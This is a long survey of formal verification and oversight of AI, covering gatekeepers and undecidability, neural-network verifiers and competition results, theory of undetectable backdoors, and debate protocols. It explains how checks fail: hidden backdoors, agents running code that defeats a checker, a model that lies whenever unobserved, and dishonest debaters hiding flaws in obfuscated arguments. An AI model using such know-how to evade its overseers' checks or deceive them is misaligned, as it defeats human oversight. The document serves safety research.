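A gatekeeper can also let the program run and stop it from opening the safe. This works for forbidden actions that the gatekeeper can recognise, but it cannot prevent the program from failing to answer. Enforcing honesty this way would require the gatekeeper to recognise lies.

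### Two million random programs

To find out how common the difficult cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. He then tested a gatekeeper that ran each program for a limited number of steps and permitted it if nothing bad had happened.

With an 8-step test, the gatekeeper permitted none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. For the longest programs, the error rate fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

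For confidentiality, the gatekeeper wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the program's length, however long the test ran. With the longest test, 4,096 steps, all 5,434 wrongly rejected programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test ended. A gatekeeper that ignored differences in length would avoid these errors, but it would permit programs that leak the secret by staying silent.

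Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper and is otherwise rare. His experiment is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because he left out every program whose behaviour his methods couldn't determine, and those are the ones most likely to be difficult. Random strings of instructions also don't resemble code that a person or an AI writes for a purpose.

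The experiment does show that the small error rate Alfonseca and colleagues hope for can only be an average over some collection of programs, not a guarantee for each one. Pérez-Acle proves that if a randomized method gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least two-thirds, an ordinary algorithm could solve the problem with certainty. The algorithm would add up the probabilities of the method's possible runs until the total for one verdict passed one half. Since no algorithm can solve the problem, any such method must fall short of two-thirds on some programs, and an adversary can choose those.

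### Choosing programs that can be verified

Undecidability can't apply to a single program, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct procedure for that program. We don't know which one is correct for the Goldbach program.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate undecidability with "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them for every size. Their 2021 paper listed about 40 five-state machines that researchers believed, but had not proved, would never stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, using methods that each handled many machines and separate proofs for the hardest ones.

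Designers also have the advantage of choosing which program to build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. If designers start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems with that property.

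Engineers already prove that some ordinary programs behave as required. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program specifies. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Their developers wrote the programs and proofs to fit each other, and didn't need an algorithm that could judge every compiler or kernel. With proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a proof to each program, and the recipient only has to check the proof.

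Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this can help with superintelligence, because such machines would use Turing-complete languages (languages that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as input. But C with unlimited memory is also Turing-complete, and this didn't prevent the proof about seL4. Specifying "harm" precisely enough to prove anything about it is a more serious difficulty.

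Melo and colleagues propose that AI systems should also be guaranteed to halt. A judge function J(i, o) returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. If the model and the judge always halt, a filter can check each output and replace any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies J, even if nobody understands the model.

This guarantee is only as reliable as J. To check truthfulness, J would need access to the right answers. No judge of this kind can check honesty, because it receives only the input and output, not the model's beliefs.

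The guarantee can also fail when a model becomes part of an agent, a system that calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task. Each call may halt while the loop around it continues forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the whole process after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent the utility

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R is the reward for reaching state s, and C is a cost that keeps rising with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the safer choice. The cost makes an agent stop only if the agent actually maximises U, and whether a trained system pursues its intended goal is the very thing the verifier wants to know.

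Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues claim. In a counterexample from Pérez-Acle, a program receives a number n, runs a fixed computation for n steps, and outputs 1 if the computation has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but it always outputs 0 exactly when the computation runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. For the claim to hold, the size of the inputs must also be limited, as it is in Melo and colleagues' own example of a neural network. A verifier could then try every input in principle, though usually not in practice.

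### Are language models Turing-complete?

Whether these theorems cover language models depends on whether the models can carry out every computation. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, a single system in the class computes it for inputs of any length. Researchers have published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete and proofs that they are not. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the confusion to whether the proofs keep the model fixed as inputs get longer. Many of the positive proofs use larger transformers for longer inputs instead of a single transformer for inputs of every length.

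A larger model here may mean one with more precise numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a 2020 proof that stores the simulated machine's whole memory in the digits of the network's internal numbers, so the number of digits must grow with the memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and the number of weights fixed, but the context window, the text the model can take in at once, must grow with the memory the task requires, though not with the time.

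A real model has a fixed window and fixed precision. Suppose the window holds N tokens from a vocabulary of V, the model always picks its most likely next token, and the oldest token drops out when the window is full. The window can have at most V^N different contents. If the model runs for more steps than that, some contents must have appeared twice, and the model will repeat itself forever. A verifier could therefore decide whether the model ever stops by running it for just over V^N steps, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 20, that could mean 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

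Cui and colleagues argue that much depends on how a system handles text that doesn't fit in the window:

- If it replaces older text with a short summary, its working memory stays constant, however long the input is.
- If it reads from the front of a long text and adds each new token at the end, its memory can grow in proportion to the input.
- If it can call a tool that runs any Python program, the whole system is Turing-complete, whatever the transformer can do.

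*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its reasoning. Rounding makes the numbers that encode each token's position eventually repeat, and it can reduce the influence of some tokens to exactly zero.

Unlimited precision doesn't remove the problem completely. If a transformer has L layers and the input has n tokens, changing one token other than the last changes the output scores for the next token by at most

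C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the model. With two layers, the factor after C falls from about 0.007 for a thousand tokens to about 0.00001 for a million. Two long sums that differ in one digit may need different answers, but the model can't favour the right answer in both cases by any fixed margin once the sums are long enough.

Qiao and colleagues then add a memory, simple tools and a loop that calls the transformer repeatedly. They prove that for every Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory), some agent of this kind performs the same computation, so no algorithm can verify the behaviour of every such agent. A designer might still be able to verify a particular agent, such as one whose tools can't perform the forbidden action.

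The theorem requires memory that can grow without limit. Real agents have finite storage and usually run under a time limit, so their behaviour is, strictly speaking, decidable. But an agent that can write and run its own code can run a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts, so Pérez-Acle's result about time limits still matters. In the worst case, a verifier that is always right can't do much better than running the code in a sandbox until the time is up.

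## Can a finite neural network be verified when its weights are known?

A single pass through a neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. A computer can also represent only finitely many inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all, and undecidability is not an obstacle. Trying every input would usually take far too long, however, and it is an open question how much faster a verifier can be if it knows the weights.

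### What a verifier proves

A network verifier works with a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), it tries to prove that

Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a cat by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and S might contain every label other than "cat". A proof covers every image in X, including those nobody tests.

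Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from neurons that add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. This operation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tiny network of this kind has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. If x is positive, the first neuron passes x on and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y is again at most 1. If x is 0, y is 0. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

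### Why the cases multiply

Once a verifier knows which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest value over a region with flat sides. The difficulty is that n neurons can have up to 2^n on-off patterns, which is about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

Many combinations of on and off neurons never occur, whatever the input. If a network has two inputs and one layer of 32 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Since 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, a verifier has at most 529 cases to check, instead of the roughly four billion combinations of 32 on-off states. The number of cases grows much faster when the network has many inputs or many layers.

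In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that this growth is probably unavoidable in general. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets given linear conditions makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets others. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here the input is the proof, because anyone can run the network on it. Every problem in NP can be quickly translated into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

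Katz and colleagues proved this by translating logical puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so the network can count the failed clauses with one neuron per clause. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can also sum ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables, since this expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether the count and the sum can both be zero for the same input can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

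The definition of NP requires short proofs for only one of the two answers, which matters for safety. An offending input is a short proof that a network is unacceptable. Nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every acceptable network, and if NP ≠ coNP, as most experts expect, none exists.

### Transformers that count

Verification can be much harder still for a transformer that takes texts of any length as input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised transformer that accepts or rejects each text and uses "unique hard attention". At each attention step, every position in the text takes information only from the one other position with the highest score, whereas real models take a weighted average over many positions. The verifier has to decide whether the transformer accepts any text at all.

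Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. It is certain that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

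Verification is difficult because a small transformer can require its input to count to a very large number. It can check that a text lists the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, because attention can find the previous number and compare the two. With n-digit numbers, the transformer then accepts only texts with 2^n entries. These entries can label the columns of a much longer, 2^n-digit number. By looking back to the last entry with the same label, the transformer can compare each row with the row above it, and so check that the long number also goes up by one each time. The shortest text it accepts then has about 2^(2^n) rows. For n = 10, that is roughly 10^308 rows, and the transformer would reject every shorter text a verifier tried.

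No real model can read a text of that length. If the context window is limited and the verifier's running time may grow with the window, the problem is back in NP, because an accepted text is a proof that the verifier can check by running the model. The theorem leaves open how succinct transformers with ordinary averaging attention can be. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't hold such large counters. They also prove a tighter upper limit on the difficulty for one restricted kind, in which each position attends only to positions on its left and ties are resolved in favour of the leftmost position.

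### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Katz and colleagues also built Reluplex, a solver that splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. Given enough time, an exact solver like this either proves the property or finds an input that violates it, so it is sound and complete. In the worst case, it takes exponential time.

Bound propagation avoids the cases by calculating limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. In the tiny network, x lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between 0 and 2. These limits are correct but don't prove that y stays below 1.5, because they allow both neurons to output 1 at once, which can't happen.

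Sloping limits do better than constant ones. For x between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the property without considering any cases.

In larger networks even sloping limits are usually too loose, and the error grows from layer to layer. The best tools therefore combine limits with splitting. If the limits don't give an answer, the tool splits one neuron or the input region in two, calculates tighter limits for each half, and repeats this until it has checked every part. This can still take exponential time, but a good limit may cover an enormous number of patterns in one step.

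### What current verifiers can do

Thirteen tools took part in the main track of the field's annual competition in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems within the time limits. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182 others. These are some of its results:

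| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which turns to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | Not stated | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 27 | 11 | 22 |
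| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks show that verification can be much faster in practice than the worst case suggests. Each network has 300 neurons, so it has up to 10^90 on-off patterns. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of under two minutes per problem.

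A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem about VGGNet16 but only 62% of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. These rates also depend on which problems a benchmark includes. The transformer benchmark, for example, left out cases that a simple method could prove and cases where its designers could find a violation.

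Running a verifier on a whole test set gives a fairer measure. One network, trained to be easy to verify, labeled 83.5% of 10,000 small images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still give the right label after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network trained in the same way for changes of up to 8/255 labeled only 57.2% of the images correctly and was proved robust to such changes on 35.5%.

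Frontier language models are much larger than any of these networks. Developers often don't publish their models' sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and almost nine million times as many as the vision transformers. The properties in the competition are also far more modest than those people would want to verify in a language model, since most concern tiny changes to one image. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of practical verification, and the competition results are consistent with that.

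Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 vision-transformer properties. That result may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the designers had removed the known violations from this benchmark, so a tool that approved everything would have done equally well. The second-placed tool, which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had no recorded wrong answers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs on a computer.

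### Proofs from a model's mechanism

General-purpose verifiers work without any information about how a network does its task. Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether such information helps in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers to pick out the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on each one's accuracy over all possible lists.

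The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each additional number multiplies that by 64. But Gross and colleagues had found that the models did the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to into the answer. A proof can therefore check how strongly attention is weighted towards one number over another and how reliably the copying works, which involves far fewer combinations than there are lists.

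The shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in the weights that fitted no explanation. A short proof has to assume that these all add up in the worst possible way. This problem is likely to be worse in larger models. The guarantee is also an average, so a proof of 95% accuracy does not show which 5% of answers may be wrong.

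*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies proof methods to GPT-2, a real language model, though an old and small one with 124 million weights. It certifies findings about attention in the first two layers for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. A method based on sloping bounds had beaten plain intervals on smaller models but did worse than them on GPT-2, so results on toy models may not carry over even to a model of this size.

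### Testing the trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. A verifier can have any two of these properties. Exact solvers lack tractability, bound propagation lacks completeness, and a verifier that approves everything lacks soundness.

Agarwal gives a statistical reason and a computational one. For the statistical reason, Agarwal extends the threshold example to every fast verifier, arguing that such a verifier can make only finitely many queries.

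This argument fails if the verifier can read the weights. Agarwal's own definition allows this, since the verifier takes the system itself as input. Agarwal writes that even a verifier able to solve every NP problem couldn't tell a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 without a query in between, but a verifier that can read the weights could compare the two numbers directly. The same mistake undermines the claim that the statistical barrier would survive if P equalled NP, because a verifier could then read a ReLU network's weights and quickly decide any property of the kind Katz and colleagues studied.

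The statistical argument does apply to outsiders who can only ask questions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a version for finite sets of inputs, in which a sound verifier limited to queries may need about as many queries as there are inputs. (The verifier must also be complete, since one that rejects everything needs no queries.)

The computational argument, which relies on the theorem of Katz and colleagues, establishes the trilemma for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP. But Agarwal states it for every non-trivial property of a network's behaviour, which is too broad. For example, "outputs 0 when all the inputs are 0" is a non-trivial property, and running the network once decides it. Rice's theorem covers properties like this for programs in general only because a program might never finish.

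The hardness result is also a worst-case claim. It implies that every fast and sound verifier rejects some acceptable network, but that network could be an encoded logic problem that nobody would train. In *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the theorems of Agarwal, Katz and Bergsträßer to argue against the prospect of general guarantees, but accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Developers choose which networks to build, and they can train them to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate.

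Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the trilemma either. It used a network with two inputs and 32 neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bounds certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but were inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more, which Agarwal presents as the gap that the statistical theorem predicts. But interval bounds are computed from the weights, without queries, so the theorem doesn't explain their failure. The network has at most 529 cases, few enough for an exact solver to check them all. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so its output may not have been at least 0.5 throughout the square.

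### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Worst cases matter more when an adversary builds the network. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the weights.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues study when defence against backdoors is possible. They describe a game in which an attacker chooses a function from a known class. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its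 trigger, and must say which pair it received. The class is defendable if some defender can nearly always do this.

The defender only has to judge whether a given input is a trigger, not find one. If functions in the class are easy to learn from examples, the defender can run the suspect function on random inputs, train a copy on the answers, and compare the two on the given input. Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to learn a copy that is right on 99% of inputs, and the attacker changed at most one answer in 100,000. The chance that any of those examples has a changed answer is at most 1%. Otherwise, the copy learns the original function and disagrees with the altered one on the trigger, unless the copy is wrong there. The defender therefore catches at least 98% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs.

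This works only if the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could pick an input on which the copy was likely to be wrong anyway.

With unlimited computing power, defence is possible roughly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. With limited computing power, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but a class can be easier to defend than to learn.

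Decision trees are an example of this. Suppose a tree has 1,000 end points and asks a different yes-or-no question about the input at each step. Fewer than one random input in 1,000 needs 20 or more questions. But an attacker who may change the tree's output on only one input in a trillion almost always has to put the trigger at the end of a path with at least 20 questions, because shorter paths cover too many inputs. The defender can therefore look for the trigger just by counting the questions each input needs.

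Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. It is an open question whether one works for the networks that ordinary training produces. The random trigger is also a strong assumption. If a model lies whenever nobody is checking, its trigger may be common in use, and a copy trained on its answers could learn to lie in the same situations.

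### No formula for honesty

All of these verifiers need a formula for the set of unacceptable outputs. For the aircraft networks, the formula only compares a few numbers. Großmann argues that we can't derive such a formula from human values because people disagree about them, can't fully express them and change them over time, partly under the influence of AI. Honesty is narrower and avoids some of these problems, but it also has no formula that a solver could use.

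One difficulty is specifying which inputs to check. Part of a benchmark from the competition tests whether a small classifier recognises when users ask if they are talking to a machine, since European law requires chatbots to answer this truthfully. No formula describes every way of asking, so the designers wrote variations of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right verdict everywhere in the box. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a wording that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot that answers the question.

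The definition of honesty by Friedl and colleagues requires a model to give the answer that is most probable according to its own beliefs. To check a network against this definition, a solver would need a formula for calculating those beliefs from the network's activations, and nobody knows that formula.

The competition's newest specification language can describe several networks at once, so researchers could use a probe as a substitute and require that a model answer "yes" whenever the probe's score is above some level. For a small enough model, a verifier might prove that the answers always match the probe. If the probe had learned to track what an evaluator believes, the result would be a formally verified evaluation simulator.

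## Can a model be made to prove its answers to a weaker checker?

A verifier that certifies a whole network has to cover every input, and it needs a formula for every unacceptable output. Someone who has asked a model a single question needs only a good reason to believe one answer. As with proof-carrying code, the model can attach a proof to its answer, which the user can check even though nobody understands the network that produced it.

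### Checking and finding

If you looked for the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order, you would reach 89 on the 24th attempt. If somebody told you that the factors are 89 and 97, you could confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

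As far as anyone knows, some questions have no short proofs of this kind. One example is whether two networks of points and lines, each with thousands of numbered points, have the same shape. If they do, a renumbering that turns one into the other proves it. If they don't, nobody has found a kind of written proof that is short for every pair.

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, get around this by letting the verifier ask questions. Suppose a powerful prover claims that the two networks have different shapes:

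1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The verifier renumbers its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which network it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every response is right.

If the shapes differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which network the renumbered copy came from. If the shapes are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either network, so it contains no information about the coin flip. Any prover will then be right half the time, and will answer correctly in all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

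The verifier can't compare the networks itself, but it only has to toss coins and shuffle numbers. The one-in-a-million risk comes from the coin tosses, so it is the same however powerful or cunning the prover is. The verifier must keep the results of the tosses secret, because a prover that could see them would always give the right response.

Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a fast verifier can check every problem in PSPACE by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier can check even more with two provers who can't communicate, because it can check their answers against each other. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), this lets a polynomial-time verifier check exponentially long computations.

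These theorems apply only to problems with exact mathematical definitions, but people also want to verify work that includes human judgements, such as whether a scientific study has a serious flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box that a computation can consult. They point out that Shamir's theorem is false in general for such computations, so they make two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that need only one prover in this setting.

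### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them compete in a zero-sum debate. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things.

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where the argument ends, not everything about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to settle whether this is true in any given setting.

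They also use complexity theory to show what debate could achieve in principle. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and they repeat this until the range is a single number.

| Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes |
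|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 9 is 3 × 3. For a range of 2^300 numbers, 300 halvings would be enough, even though no computer could test every number in the range.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when two agents debate perfectly. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions in P, and one who checks a single agent's proof can answer questions in NP. But the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy for real debates.

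"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had almost no other information. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. With 2^300 numbers, he would need the exact number of primes in each half. The theorem assumes that he can work this out, but a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

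In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

One example is a debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof behind the standard test contains a mistake, without saying where.

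Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and so nobody should expect to find the flaw. But in the physics debates, they found no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. If the judge checks one randomly chosen step at the end of each debate, each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and the judge would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of finding it. A judge with time for that many checks could read the whole argument instead.

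Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions with a written proof that a fast checker could verify using random choices. They had no fix, but they didn't prove that none exists.

### Writing out every step

Debate could save human effort even when a conclusion has a written proof. In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the task is a list of instructions, some of which require human judgement. One debater, Alice, carries them out and writes down every step. The other, Bob, looks for a mistaken step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw inside an intractable claim, because each step is small enough for a person to judge. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

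People often disagree, so the full protocol treats human judgements as random. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge polls people and compares the share who see a flaw with Alice's figure.

Small errors in these figures could add up over a long task, so the theorem assumes a stability condition. If the probability of every human judgement changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. If K is 2, shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than two points.

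The number of human judgements then depends on K but not on the length of the task. The published protocol still needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K = 1, so nobody could run it as written, though the constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible.

The main limitation is that Alice has to write out a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. For a large computer program, she would have to explain every part. The theorem also defines a correct answer as the one people would judge to be correct, so if they reliably make a mistake, the winning debater may be an evaluation simulator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people misjudge some questions.

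### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate protocol meant to work without the complete argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off he is, but she loses points if she gets the direction wrong. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

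Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and makes one subclaim for each, that it contains no factor. For simplicity, suppose exactly one subclaim is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says this and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she can't show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong.

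A dishonest Bob can use the same method against an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob insists that exactly one is false and again gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by correcting him. With 1,000 subclaims, he would be 0.1 points off on each.

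The protocol therefore has a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that 60 of 90 studies found that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies did. This argument has ρ = 4, because 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If Bob doesn't know which 15, he has to give each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can easily challenge a misjudgement that large.

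If the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With five levels, this is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and one in a million for ρ = 10. Any argument with ten subclaims at each level is stable with ρ = 10, so the condition limits how weak the training signal may be. The original version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, and a revision in July 2026 corrected this.

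Only completeness needs stability. Even against unstable arguments, some Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low using computation bounded relative to hers. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee has no practical value for 90 studies in a single round. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

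Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their protocol as mitigating the obfuscated-arguments problem, which is a more accurate description than their title. The protocol rejects all unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. An honest expert whose only argument is long and unstable will therefore lose, and Barnes and Christiano had worried about such arguments. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still get some wrong.

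### Debates with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 with language models as judges. The researchers accounted for judges' beliefs before the debate, since a judge who already knew the answer would make debate look more effective than it is. They also had several judges assess the same debate, because groups often judge better than individuals.

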